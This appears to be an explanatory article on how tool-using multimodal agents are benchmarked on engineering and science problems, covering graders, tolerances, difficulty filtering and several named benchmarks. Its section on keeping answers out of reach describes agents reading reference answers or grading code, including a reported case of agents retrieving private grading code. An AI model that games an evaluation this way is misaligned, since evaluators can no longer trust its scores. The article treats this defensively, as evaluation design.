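# How tool-using multimodal agents are evaluated on engineering and science problems with reference answers

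## What these tests consist of

A multimodal agent is a language model that accepts images as well as text and runs in a loop in which it can call outside programs, read what they return and continue until it answers. These programs, such as calculators, simulators, plotting programs and databases, are its tools. To measure how well agents do engineering and science, researchers give them problems with known answers and compare the agents' answers with those. A published set of such problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, is called a benchmark.

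*A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes older multimodal models as taking a fixed input and producing a single output. An agent instead works in a loop, choosing each action based on what has happened so far. This makes agents harder to test, because an early mistake can affect every later step.

### A beam problem

A small structural engineering problem contains all the parts of such a test. A drawing shows a solid steel cantilever, a beam fixed into a wall at one end and free at the other. The beam is 2.0 m long, 96 mm wide and 100 mm deep, with a load of 1.5 kN at the free end. The text gives the stiffness of the steel (Young's modulus, E = 200 GPa) and the stress at which it starts to deform permanently (the yield stress, 250 MPa). The agent must give the maximum bending stress, the deflection of the free end and the factor of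 safety against yield. Each of these is a sub-question, a part of the task that a grader can check separately.

The text also has to include an instruction to ignore the beam's own weight. A steel beam of this size weighs about 1.5 kN, as much as the load, and including that weight would raise the maximum stress by about half. Without the instruction, two competent engineers could reach different correct answers.

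The load bends the beam most at the wall, where the bending moment M is the load P times the length L:

M = PL = 1,500 N × 2.0 m = 3,000 N·m

How well the cross-section resists bending depends on its second moment of area, I. For a rectangle of width b and depth h:

I = bh³/12 = 0.096 × 0.100³ / 12 = 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴

The stress is greatest at the top and bottom faces, at a distance c = 0.05 m from the middle of the section:

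σ = Mc/I = 3,000 × 0.05 / (8.0 × 10⁻⁶) = 18.75 MPa

For the deflection, the moment at a distance x from the wall is P(L − x), and the curvature of the beam there is that moment divided by EI. Integrating twice, with no slope and no deflection at the wall, gives the standard formula for the free end:

δ = PL³/(3EI) = 1,500 × 2.0³ / (3 × 200 × 10⁹ × 8.0 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.0025 m = 2.5 mm

The factor of safety is the yield stress divided by the maximum stress, 250/18.75 = 13.3. The steel stays far below yield, so the elastic formulas hold. The three results, 18.75 MPa, 2.5 mm and 13.3, are the reference answers, meaning the answers treated as correct in the benchmark.

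### One run, from problem to score

A run starts when the harness, the software around the model, sends the model the problem text, the drawing, the required form of the answer and a description of each tool. The model writes some reasoning, then either an answer or a request to use a tool. In one common format, the model writes the tool's name and inputs as a short structured entry between special markers. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. One such request, with its inputs and result, is a tool call.

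On the beam problem, a sensible agent would read the dimensions off the drawing, write a few lines of Python using the formulas above, send them to a code interpreter and get three numbers back. It might make a second call to check the deflection another way. It would then write its final answer, and the loop would end.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this alternation of thought, action and observation. A thought changes nothing outside the model and only adds to the text on which the model bases its next step. The model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action, a failure that a harness has to allow for. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop of this kind and stops each attempt after 50 rounds of tool calls.

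A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. A grader scores either the whole trajectory or only the final answer. In Shen and colleagues' procedure, the model first rewrites its final response in a fixed template. A program then compares the entries with the reference answers, allowing a numeric tolerance of 0.05. If the only mismatch is in the wording of a text entry, GPT-4.1 determines whether the two versions mean the same thing.

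Tolerance usually means the largest relative difference from the reference answer that still counts as correct. If the reference answer is 18.75 MPa and the tolerance is 1%, any stress between about 18.56 and 18.94 MPa would pass. Some tolerance is necessary, if only because one agent might round a factor of safety to 13.3 and another to 13.33.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes three kinds of grader: program code, language models and human experts. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. A language model grader, or LLM judge, can handle free wording, but its verdicts can vary and someone has to check them against human ones. Human experts are slow and expensive, but they set the standard for the other two. Code suits the beam problem, which has three numbers to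 check.

Anthropic cautions that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together, so the same model can score differently in another harness. It also cautions that output varies between runs. If an agent solves a task in 75% of attempts, it will succeed in all of three attempts about 42% of the time (0.75³) and in at least one of them about 98% of the time. The same agent can therefore score very differently depending on whether a benchmark counts the best of several attempts or requires all of them to succeed.

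Many benchmarks also store a reference path, a recorded sequence of steps or tool calls known to lead to the reference answer. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 828 tasks with images and videos, includes one for each task. Each step records the tool, the inputs it received and the result it returned. For the beam, a reference path might have a single tool call, consisting of the Python program, its inputs and its three results. An agent that used a simulator could reach the same answers by a different path.

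### What the tools return

The tools in these tests differ most usefully in what they give back to the agent.

| Tool | What it returns | On the beam problem |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code interpreter | The result of the arithmetic or program it received | Evaluates the three formulas |
| Simulator | The behaviour of a modelled system, such as the displacement at each point of a structure | Gives a deflection near 2.5 mm without the agent supplying a formula |
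| Visualiser | A picture, or the location of a picture file | Draws the bent shape of the beam |
| Look-up tool | A stored fact or record | Would supply the yield stress of a named steel if the text had left it out |

Shen and colleagues sort their tools by role into query, computation, analysis and visualisation, with no separate class for simulators. In engineering, it is useful to distinguish simulators from calculators. A calculator evaluates whatever formula the agent sends, so a wrong formula gives a wrong answer. A simulator already contains the physics, but the agent must describe the system to it correctly, and the result depends on settings such as how finely the program divides the structure into a mesh. The result may also differ slightly from the textbook answer. For example, a three-dimensional model of the beam would include the small extra deflection from shear, about 0.005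 mm, which the formula above leaves out.

The agent has to read information from a picture before using it, so a visualiser can lead to errors in reading as well as in calculation. A look-up tool may return an accurate value for the wrong material or temperature. Some benchmarks add perception tools, which read the text in an image or count the objects in it. On the beam problem, such a tool could return the dimensions written on the drawing.

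### A misread drawing

Suppose the agent misreads 2.0 m in the drawing as 2.05 m, but then picks the right formulas, writes a correct program and copies the results accurately. The code interpreter reports no error, because 2.05 is a valid input and the interpreter never receives the drawing.

| Result | Varies with | With 2.00 m | With 2.05 m | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum bending stress | L | 18.75 MPa | 19.22 MPa | +2.5% |
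| End deflection | L³ | 2.50 mm | 2.69 mm | +7.7% |
| Factor of safety | 1/L | 13.3 | 13.0 | −2.4% |

A single misreading of 2.5% makes all three results wrong by different amounts. The deflection has the largest error because it grows with the cube of the length. An engineer would reach the same conclusion from either set of numbers about whether the beam would yield, but different conclusions about whether its deflection would stay below 2.6 mm.

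### History

Earlier question sets in this field gave the model no tools. *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, which has 21,208 multiple-choice questions from school curricula, 48.7% of them with an image. The model picked an option, and a program checked it. GPT-3 could not take images, so another model first captioned each one. With worked explanations in its prompt, GPT-3 answered 75.17% of the questions correctly.

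*SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contains 869 university-level problems from ten physics, chemistry and mathematics textbooks. Of these, 177 include figures. The problems have no answer options, and each answer is a single number. If a textbook problem asked for several results, either only the first was kept or the problem was split up, so the beam problem would have become one task or three.

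SciBench also tested some tool use by having models write code in Python and the Wolfram language. One example shows how a tool can remove one kind of error and leave room for another. The task was to find the ratio of the energy that a hot body gives off at two wavelengths, and the correct answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. Without code, GPT-4 found the right formula but got the arithmetic wrong. When it wrote a Python program for the arithmetic, it put one of the wavelengths in the wrong place in the formula and got 3.95 × 10³³. In the version of the study published in 2024, which tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the best scores were 43.22% on the text problems and 13.8% on those with figures.

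MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images, is the same type of test. *A Survey on Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) lists it under both natural science and engineering. Shen and colleagues class it with ScienceQA and SciBench as static question answering, because the model has nothing to explore or try out.

General tests of tool use followed in 2023 and 2024. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions, some with a file attached, that are meant to be simple but tedious for people and to have one short answer. In one, GPT-4 receives a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and must total the food sales, excluding drinks. It writes code to open the file, sums five columns and gives $89,706.00, which matches the reference answer. A program checks answers by near-exact match. The researchers did not prescribe tools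 or a route to the answer, reasoning that most of the questions have several good ones.

In November 2023, people answered 92% of the GAIA questions correctly and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. Claude Opus 4 had the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025), 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions. It scored 57.6% with a different harness and setting.

*m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) grades the agent's plan instead of its answer, because a wrong final answer does not show whether the model planned badly or a tool failed. A typical task needs two or three of the 33 available tools. For example, an image classifier identifies a garment as a kimono, and an encyclopedia search then explains what a kimono is. The grader compares the tools the model names with those in a reference plan, using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the named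 tools that belong in the plan) and recall (the share of the plan's tools that the model named). A model that names two of three correct tools and adds a wrong one scores two thirds. Other measures cover the names of the tools' inputs and whether the plan runs.

The requests in m&m's tend to spell out the steps. In *GTA*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) wanted requests closer to those of real users, which leave the agent to work out which tools it needs. One of their 229 tasks shows a photograph with sodas and asks what they cost according to the menu. The agent has to count the sodas, read the price and multiply. Annotators called the tools by hand to check that each task was possible, according to the project page, and then recorded a chain of calls that worked. GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks in 2024, and most other models fewer than a quarter.

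GTA offered 14 tools in what *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) calls a stateless setting, where one call leaves nothing behind for the next. More recent science and engineering tests place the agent in a working environment, where its actions have lasting effects. SciAgentGym, the environment for the benchmark SciAgentBench, gives the agent a file system, scientific databases and a Python interpreter. The agent cannot alter the files that come with the problem, but its output stays in a working folder for later steps. A failed call returns an error message that the agent can use. In one chemistry task, Shen and colleagues asked an agent which of four molecules had the lowest shape score. A call for the molecules' three-dimensional properties failed because an input was missing. The agent supplied the input and reached the answer after 20 tool calls in all.

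### Three views on scoring

When an environment records every call, graders can examine an agent's steps as well as its final answer, and researchers disagree about how much of this record should count. Some would grade only the final answer and count a task as solved only if everything it asks for is correct. Others would give partial credit, so that an agent with two right results out of three scores higher than an agent with none. There is also a case for grading the steps as well as the answer, because an agent can reach the right number through unsound work or miss it through a single slip.

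## How problems and tools are chosen

A benchmark's designers choose the problems, decide which tools to supply and make sure that the agent can reach each answer. These choices limit what a score can mean. Scores will be low, for example, if earlier models failed the problems, and high if the tools carry out most of each solution. The tools supplied vary between benchmarks. SciAgentBench supplies a toolkit written for the test, FEABench a commercial simulation program, and MatToolBench a computer loaded with materials science software.

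### SciAgentBench

SciAgentBench has 259 tasks with 1,134 sub-questions, or about four per task. Of the tasks, 109 are in physics, 81 in chemistry, 37 in materials science and 32 in the life sciences. About 65% include an image, such as a spectrum or a phase diagram.

To build the benchmark, Shen and colleagues started with about 5,000 problems from five existing question sets. They gave each problem to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and discarded it if the models' average accuracy was above 50%. They then worked through the remaining problems with the tools, kept only those for which a complete sequence of calls led to the answer, and used that sequence as the reference path. Finally, experts checked that each problem needed several steps of reasoning.

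The toolkit contains 1,780 typed tools, each of which accepts and returns only stated kinds of data. A chemistry tool, for example, might take a molecule's structure written as a line of text and return a number. Most of the tools are wrappers around established scientific software. During a test, the agent sees only the tools relevant to its task, often four or five.

One task shows how much a typed tool can do. It asks for the greatest safe load on a square truss of five steel rods, and then for the safe load if the force acts in the opposite direction. The rods are 40 mm in diameter, and the sides of the square are 1 m long. In one of the two directions, the diagonal rod carries the whole load in compression. Its length L is √2 m, its second moment of area I is πd⁴/64 = 1.257 × 10⁻⁷ m⁴, and the required safety factor n is 1.8. Euler's formula for the buckling of a slender rod then gives:

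F = π²EI/(nL²) = π² × 200 × 10⁹ × 1.257 × 10⁻⁷ / (1.8 × 2) = 68.9 kN

One tool in the kit does this whole calculation, and the agent only has to supply the direction of the force, which the drawing shows. A small model that Shen and colleagues had trained for tool use called the tool once for each direction and got 68.9 kN and 194.9 kN. The reference answers are 189.6 kN for the direction in the drawing and 68.9 kN for the reverse. The model misread the drawing and gave the two loads the wrong way round, but the grader still marked its answer correct.

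Shen and colleagues tested 19 models with and without tools. The table gives task success rates. A task is a success only if the model answers every sub-question correctly. The last two columns are for runs with tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tasks of up to 3 steps | Tasks of 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 41.3% | 58.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 35.9% | 57.4% | 20.3% |
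| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 32.6% | 54.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended thinking | 28.9% | 28.8% | 51.0% | 14.5% |
| Average of all 19 models | 23.3% | 28.3% | 47.4% | 16.4% |

Tools helped most models, but by very different amounts. The average gain was 8.4 percentage points in the life sciences, where many tasks need a database look-up, and only 2.5 points in physics. These gains may not be due to tools alone, because the prompt for the runs with tools also told the model to plan before acting.

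Scores fell steeply as tasks got longer. The study's abstract gives slightly different figures for GPT-5, 60.6% and 30.9%. The scoring rule may explain part of the fall, since a longer task can offer more chances to get one sub-question wrong. The groups are also small, with 54 tasks in the group of shortest tasks and 79 in the group of longest.

The number of tool calls had a weak negative correlation with success (r = −0.18). Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and solved 41.3%. This does not show that calls do harm, since an agent that is stuck will often keep making them. In one task, the agent had to find how much torque a steel rod and an aluminium tube could withstand together. After four calls, it had the stiffness of both parts, which was enough to work out how they share the torque. It then calculated the stress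 in each part for a small trial torque, and repeated those two calls with the same inputs until it reached the 50-round limit. After a failed call, the median model changed its next action only about a third of the time.

The May 2026 revision of the study still reports only models from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026.

### Filtering by difficulty

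A test that every model passes cannot rank them, so designers have good reason to remove easy problems. But the scores then depend on which models were used for filtering. GPT-5 scored 32.3% without tools on problems selected partly because it had trouble with them, and it would almost certainly have scored higher on the original 5,000.

Luck can also distort results when designers discard the problems a model has solved. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about 50, and the designers discard those. If the same model tries the other 50 again, it will solve about 25 of them, although it failed them all the first time. If it had tools only for the second attempt, readers might wrongly credit the tools with the improvement. Shen and colleagues avoid this error by comparing runs with and without tools on the finished benchmark.

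Filtering can also favour some models over others. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were used to filter the problems and were then tested on those that remained, which had been selected partly because these two models failed them. Claude Sonnet 4 and most of the other models did not have this disadvantage. GPT-5 still came first, so the filter cannot explain its lead, though it may have narrowed it. DeepSeek-R1, which was also used for filtering, accepts only text, so it would usually fail problems that depended on a picture, making them more likely to be kept.

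Errors in the reference answers cause more trouble. A problem with a wrong reference answer looks hard because good models' correct answers are marked wrong. If 5% of 5,000 candidate problems have wrong reference answers, and the filter removes 80% of the sound problems but none of the faulty ones, 950 sound problems and 250 faulty ones remain. The faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. A filter of this kind therefore needs the later checks with tools and experts.

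In *ToolGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of filtering model matters. They had GPT-5.5 write 500 multiple-choice questions for FEniCSx, a free program for finite-element analysis, which divides an object into many small elements and approximately solves the equations of physics across them. For 478 questions, an accompanying program reproduced the proposed answer. Zhang and colleagues then looked for questions that models could answer without the software, counting a question as solved if a model chose the right option in at least two of three attempts.

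GPT-5.4 solved 127 of the 478 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 55 of those 127, but it solved 95 that GPT-5.4 had failed. Using one model rather than the other to select questions would therefore have produced a quite different benchmark. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because guessing among four options would meet the two-out-of-three rule on about 16% of questions, or roughly 75 of the 478.

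The two models left 256 questions unsolved. GPT-5.5, with more reasoning but still no software, solved 121 of them, far more than the roughly 40 expected from guessing, so a question that seems to need a tool may only need a better model. SciAgentBench has the same weakness because its filter used models from 2025.

The order of the answer options affected which questions seemed easy. In the first version of the filter, the order was fixed and C was correct for 44% of the questions. GPT-5.4 chose C in 66% of its attempts. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options, 191 of the 260 questions that had seemed easy no longer did.

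Finally, they gave the remaining 135 questions to a GPT-5.5 agent with FEniCSx and kept the 130 that it solved, two of which were duplicates. This step removes broken questions but also any sound question too hard for that agent, so a similar agent would score close to 100% on the finished test.

### FEABench

Designers have less control over the tools when they use a commercial program. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has models operate COMSOL Multiphysics, a finite-element engineering program, by writing code. The main set has 15 problems adapted from COMSOL's tutorials, each with a single number as its answer. Another 200 problems have no single answer and are used to compare the models' code with reference code.

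One problem concerns heat flow in a hollow cylinder with an inner radius of 20 mm, an outer radius of 100 mm and a height of 140 mm. Heat enters through a band on the inner surface, while the outer surface and both ends stay at 273.15 K. The model must find the temperature at a given point, and the correct answer is 333 K. Because the cylinder is symmetric about its axis, the model can describe it as a rectangle that COMSOL rotates. It must then set the conductivity and boundary conditions, create a mesh, run the solver and export the temperature.

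Gemini 1.5 Pro mistakenly created a three-dimensional model at the start and tried to put the rectangle in it. That command failed, as did every later command that referred to the rectangle. The problem text also contains an error, although people had checked it. It says the point is on the inner surface but gives the point's radius as 40 mm, twice the inner radius.

The best agent also used Gemini 1.5 Pro. It generated 20 solutions to each problem and then made 20 correction attempts using COMSOL's error messages. On average, 88% of its lines of code ran, but an LLM judge accepted its result as genuine on only 2 of the 15 problems. Only one of those results was within 10% of the reference answer.

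Even that one was not a real solution, because the agent's result was 20 °C, a default temperature in COMSOL, and the reference answer was 18.3 °C. The judge accepted the result even though its instructions gave 20 °C as an example of a default value to reject. Mudur and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a workshop version that no model or agent had completely and correctly solved any problem.

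A tighter tolerance would have caught this case only in some units. In degrees Celsius, 20 is 9.3% more than 18.3, so a 1% tolerance would reject the default value. In kelvins, the same temperatures are 293.15 and 291.45, which differ by 0.6%, so a 1% tolerance would accept it.

The share of lines that run mainly measures whether a model knows the program's language, because a command that sets the wrong temperature on the wrong surface still runs.

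These models date from 2024. In ToolGate, 130 of 135 answers were correct, which shows that by September 2026 an agent could operate finite-element software reliably on some problems. However, those questions were easier because they offered four options and the agent could write ordinary Python.

### MatToolBench

*MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 204 tasks in which the agent has to use software much as a materials scientist would. The tasks involve ten tools on a Windows computer. The agent operates five desktop programs by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. It uses three materials databases and a Python library through code alone, and OriginPro, a plotting program, through both the screen and code. Eight of the tasks require moving work from one tool to another.

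One hard task, for example, uses Avantage, a program for analysing X-ray measurements of surfaces. The agent must open a carbon spectrum, copy it to a second window, add 3,333 to the copy, arrange the two windows one above the other and save the result under a given name. The task involves little science, and the difficulty is finding the right controls on crowded toolbars. In a similar task, an agent clicked the wrong icons so often that it opened 19 data windows.

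GPT-5.4 had the highest overall success rate of the seven models, at 34.3%. It also led on the code tasks, with 45.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on the desktop programs, with 25.0%. On the desktop programs, the better models typically met about half of the individual requirements but completed only a fifth to a quarter of the tasks. Models from the same or similar families had scored between 41.6% and 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer use, but in runs of up to 100 steps instead of 50.

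Scores for different tools are hard to compare because the graders check different things.

| Tool | Best task success rate | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs | 25.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | The final state of the screen and any saved files |
| Materials Project database | 25.0% (Doubao Seed 1.8 and Qwen3-VL-235B) | Values within 0.1% of the reference answer |
| Pymatgen, a Python library | 35.0% (GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-235B) | A line-by-line match with a reference file |
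| OQMD database | 50.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Values close to the reference answer |
| OriginPro | 68.8% (GPT-5.4) | An image file at the required location |
| OPTIMADE database | 85.0% (GPT-5.4) | A valid query and valid saved values |

The two highest scores are for OPTIMADE and OriginPro, which have the loosest checks. Wu and colleagues did not require one exact answer for OPTIMADE because different data providers can return different valid results. For OriginPro, a blank chart with the right file name would count as a success. A second model rates chart quality, but its rating does not affect the success rate.

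The main scores also come from runs in which the prompts explained quirks of the software and gave examples of database code. Without this help, Doubao Seed 1.8's score fell from 25% to 5% on JADE, an X-ray diffraction program, and from 20% to 0% on DigitalMicrograph, which analyses electron microscope images. JADE starts with a window open that accepts only reference patterns, and an agent that tries to load its data there gets stuck. In DigitalMicrograph, a floating panel can hide the file name that the grader needs to read, so an agent may lose a point for a file it opened correctly.

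In another JADE task, the agent had to print a report to PDF, but the computer had no printer installed. Wu and colleagues treat this as a gap in the agent's knowledge, but it looks at least as much like a fault in the environment.

Newer agents have done better on a different set of scientific programs. *ScienceCUA* (2026) reports results from November on ScienceBoard-Verified, which includes mapping software and a molecule viewer. OpenAI's Codex agent completed about 54% of the tasks on its own and 59.8% with a prepared library of instructions for the software.

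### Toolkits, professional software and open code

A typed toolkit tests whether an agent can choose suitable calculations and pass results from one to the next. But it can make a task too easy when one tool's output is almost the answer. For example, one biology question in SciAgentBench is whether replacing one plasmid (a small ring of DNA) with another in a bacterium would be easy or difficult, and how to do it. The agent called one tool that returned "Difficult" and another that returned a recommended procedure.

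Toolkits can also be unfair. Shen and colleagues required a tool to pass only 75% of its automatic tests, and some calls failed because of data-format errors unrelated to the science. A tool may also use a different method from the reference answer. In the truss task, the tool gets 194.9 kN from Euler's formula, while the reference answer of 189.6 kN matches a straight-line formula that some textbooks use for rods of this slenderness. The tool's answer is 2.8% higher, so it would be accepted with a 5% tolerance but not with a 1% tolerance.

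Professional software is closer to real work, and its solvers are better than anything an agent is likely to write during a test, but much of the difficulty comes from the interface. In FEABench, one feature appears in the tutorial as "Heat Transfer in Solids", but the code needs the name "HeatTransfer". When Mudur and colleagues put a list of valid names in the prompt, the share of valid names in Gemini 1.5 Pro's code rose from 54% to 100%, but the judge still accepted only one of its results, compared with none before.

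An open code sandbox, where the agent writes and runs its own programs, removes most of these obstacles because models are good at writing Python. It tests whether the agent can turn a physical problem into equations and solve them. Mudur and colleagues tried this on the FEABench problems with a coding agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had only general numerical libraries. The agent produced a result of an acceptable kind on 11 of the 15 problems, with an average error of 296% across the 11, and came within 10% of the reference answer on four. Without COMSOL's tested physics, it had to write every equation itself and often got them wrong. The comparison with the COMSOL agent is rough because the two used different models.

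A sandbox can make other problems too easy, because an agent that can run thousands of calculations may find an answer by trial and error when the designers wanted it to derive one. A fair comparison of agents must therefore give them the same tools. A low score in COMSOL is also weak evidence of how well an agent understands physics.

### Checking whether a task needs its image

A task may include an image without testing whether the agent can read it. Designers can check for this with an image ablation, in which they remove only the image and run the models again. If the models still solve the task more often than they would by guessing, the text probably contains all the necessary information, or the models may remember the problem from training. With agents, the designers must also delete the image from the working folder so that a tool can't open it.

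One SciAgentBench task would probably fail this check. It shows a thin film and asks which visible wavelengths are strongest in the reflected light. But the text already gives the film's thickness, 350 nm, and its refractive index, 1.4, and explains that the materials on both sides have higher indices. Light reflected from one of the two surfaces is therefore inverted, and the strongest wavelengths are:

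λ = 2 × 1.4 × 350 nm / (m + ½) = 980 nm / (m + ½)

For m = 1 and m = 2, this gives the reference answers, 653 nm and 392 nm. The problem can be solved without the picture, so the 65% figure is an upper limit on the share of SciAgentBench tasks that test vision.

If a benchmark's overall score stays the same without images, the tasks may not need them, or the models may be ignoring them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found signs of the latter in *EEE-Bench*, a set of 2,860 electrical and electronics problems. The 17 models they tested averaged between 19.48% and 46.78% and tended to overlook essential information in the images.

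Changing the image can separate the two explanations. In the beam problem, for example, a new drawing could show a length of 2.5 m instead of 2.0 m. An agent that reads the drawing should then report a deflection of 4.9 mm instead of 2.5 mm.

FEABench uses no images and describes the parts of each object in text, so it tests an agent's use of engineering software without testing vision. In MatToolBench, the database and library tasks use only text, but an agent could hardly operate the desktop programs without seeing the screen.

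### Keeping answers and graders out of reach

An agent that can run code can also look through files, so it may find the reference answers if they are on the same computer. Its score would then no longer measure how well it solves problems. This can happen without any plan to cheat, since listing the contents of a folder is a normal way to begin a task. Access to the grader can be just as damaging. For example, an agent that knew how MatToolBench grades OriginPro tasks could pass them by producing any image file with the right name.

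The danger is not hypothetical: OpenAI has reported that agents under evaluation in July 2026 retrieved private grading code.

Designers separate the agent from the answers in several ways. Zhang and colleagues start each run in a new folder that contains the question and options but not the answer or the program that produced it. In FEABench, the model that gives the agent feedback is not given the reference answer and compares the agent's result with its own rough estimate. Wu and colleagues run the grading software outside the Windows computer that the agent controls and score the final state only after the run has ended, so the agent cannot adjust its work in response to the score.

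Wu and colleagues release their reference files so that others can reproduce the scores, but those files could end up in the training data of later models. Keeping the files from the agent during a run does not prevent this.

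## The case for judging only the final answer

An agent can find the deflection of the steel beam by using the standard formula, integrating the curvature, or building a model in a simulator. Done correctly, each method gives about 2.5 mm. On the simplest view of scoring, a grader should check this number and ignore how the agent reached it.

### Reasons to ignore the steps

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to spatial transcriptomics, which measures how active each gene is at each place in a piece of tissue. In each of its 146 problems, the agent receives real data from partway through an analysis and has to produce the next result, such as the number of cells left after filtering. A program marks the result right or wrong without reading the agent's reasoning. The benchmark is meant to test "durable biological reasoning rather than method-specific implementation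 details", so Workman and colleagues worked with scientists to choose answers that stay the same under any reasonable method. A grader that compared the agent's steps with a reference path could penalise a valid alternative. Mialon and colleagues did not prescribe a method in GAIA for much the same reason.

Answer checks are also fast and repeatable. In SpatialBench's main comparison, seven models attempted every problem three times, producing 3,066 attempts. A person who spent five minutes grading each one would need about 255 hours and might give different verdicts the second time. A program always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and researchers can regrade stored answers under a new rule without running the agents again. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid LLM judges in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*,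 partly because they consider such judges a "non-deterministic, non-reproducible grading surface".

The same check works for systems that have little in common. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% on SpatialBench in a basic harness, 48.1% in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and 61.7% in a harness from LatchBio, where Workman and colleagues work. The same grading programs produced all three scores, so the grading could not have favoured LatchBio's way of working. The company could still have tuned its harness to problems of this kind.

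The steps would be harder to grade consistently across models, because a grader would see the full reasoning of some models but only a summary from others, depending on what each company returns. Ran and colleagues had this problem with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Comparing the final answer with a reference number also keeps good writing from affecting the result, whereas a reviewer can accept wrong work because it looks right. In *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved six engineering problems three times each in Abaqus, a commercial finite-element program. Claude Opus 4.8 stood in for a human engineer and reviewed the work about seven times per run. In one run, the agent reported a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign, which confuses tension with compression. Neither the agent's own checks nor the review caught the mistake,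 but comparing the result with the reference answer showed an error of 198%.

Judging only the final answer limits a benchmark to problems with a checkable answer. Workman and colleagues left out any problem they could not grade reliably without "re-introducing subjectivity", so SpatialBench covers only part of an analyst's job.

### From output to verdict

The grader first has to find the agent's final answer. On the beam problem, the output might contain a bending moment, a first estimate of the deflection and a corrected one, and a grader that picked the wrong number would mark a correct answer wrong. SpatialBench therefore requires agents to submit their answers through a special tool call, as named fields between two markers. Its grader searches the agent's messages from last to first, so it finds the latest submission.

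It then removes formatting differences that do not affect meaning. For example, 2.5e-3 and 0.0025 are the same number, and SpatialBench treats "b", "B" and "B)" as the same choice.

Ran and colleagues' grader converts units using a table of conversion factors, so 0.0025 m would match a reference answer of 2.5 mm. It also handles the constant offset between Celsius and kelvin. Conversion only works if the agent states its unit. If the agent writes 0.0025 alone, the grader treats the number as millimetres and marks the answer wrong. A well-written problem avoids this by specifying the unit for the answer.

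After these steps, the program can compare the answer with the reference. The benchmark also needs a rule for when there is no answer to compare. SpatialBench counts a run as a failure if its answer is missing or unreadable, or if it crashes or reaches the 100-step limit. All 119 runs that reached the limit used Grok models, which also averaged about seven formatting errors per problem.

Ran and colleagues are more lenient about format. If the grader cannot read a model's output, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in total. It cannot retry a readable but wrong answer. If the connection to the model's provider keeps failing, they leave the problem out of the total because the model did not cause the failure.

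A refusal contains no answer in the required form, so it normally counts as a failure. If refusals were left out of the score, an agent could raise its score by declining hard problems. An agent that answered 50 of 100 problems and got 40 right would score 80% instead of 40%. The drawback of counting refusals as failures is that a wrong answer is penalized no more than a refusal, so an unsure agent does best by guessing, even though in engineering practice a confident wrong answer can do far more harm than an admission of doubt.

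### Choices, lists, formulas and short text

For multiple-choice questions, the grading program only has to compare two letters. But with four options, an agent that guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

To grade a list, SpatialBench often measures its overlap with the reference list using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the lists share divided by the number of different items across both. If the reference answer names four cell types, and the agent names three of them and one other, the lists share three of five different items, which gives 0.6. Many SpatialBench problems require at least 0.5, so this answer would pass. It would get the same mark as a perfect list, because the overlap only determines whether the answer passes.

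Small rules about names can decide whether an answer is marked correct. SpatialBench ignores capitalization in gene names, because biologists write the same gene as COL1A1 in humans and Col1a1 in mice. It does not accept gene synonyms, since synonym lists change and some names are ambiguous. For labels such as cell types, capitalization must match, so under the published rules "mesenchymal lineage" would fail against the reference answer "Mesenchymal lineage", although the biology is the same. Workman and colleagues acknowledge that graders of this kind can be brittle.

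A correct formula can be written in many forms. For the beam's rectangular section, PL³/(3EI) and 4PL³/(Ebh³) give the same deflection, but a program that compares text would reject whichever one differs from the reference answer. A computer algebra program can substitute I = bh³/12, subtract one formula from the other and check that the result simplifies to zero. The grader can also put numbers into both formulas, but it has to try several sets because a wrong formula can match on one of them. For example, 4PL/(3EI) is wrong but gives the right deflection when L = 2, because L³ and 4L both equal 8.

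An LLM judge is most useful for short text answers. "At the wall" and "at the fixed end" describe the same place on the beam, but an exact match would fail one of them. Designers can use the judge only for such mismatches, as in SciAgentBench. It also helps to give the judge only the question and the two answers and ask whether the answers are equivalent, so that the agent's explanation cannot influence the verdict.

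### Drawings and plots

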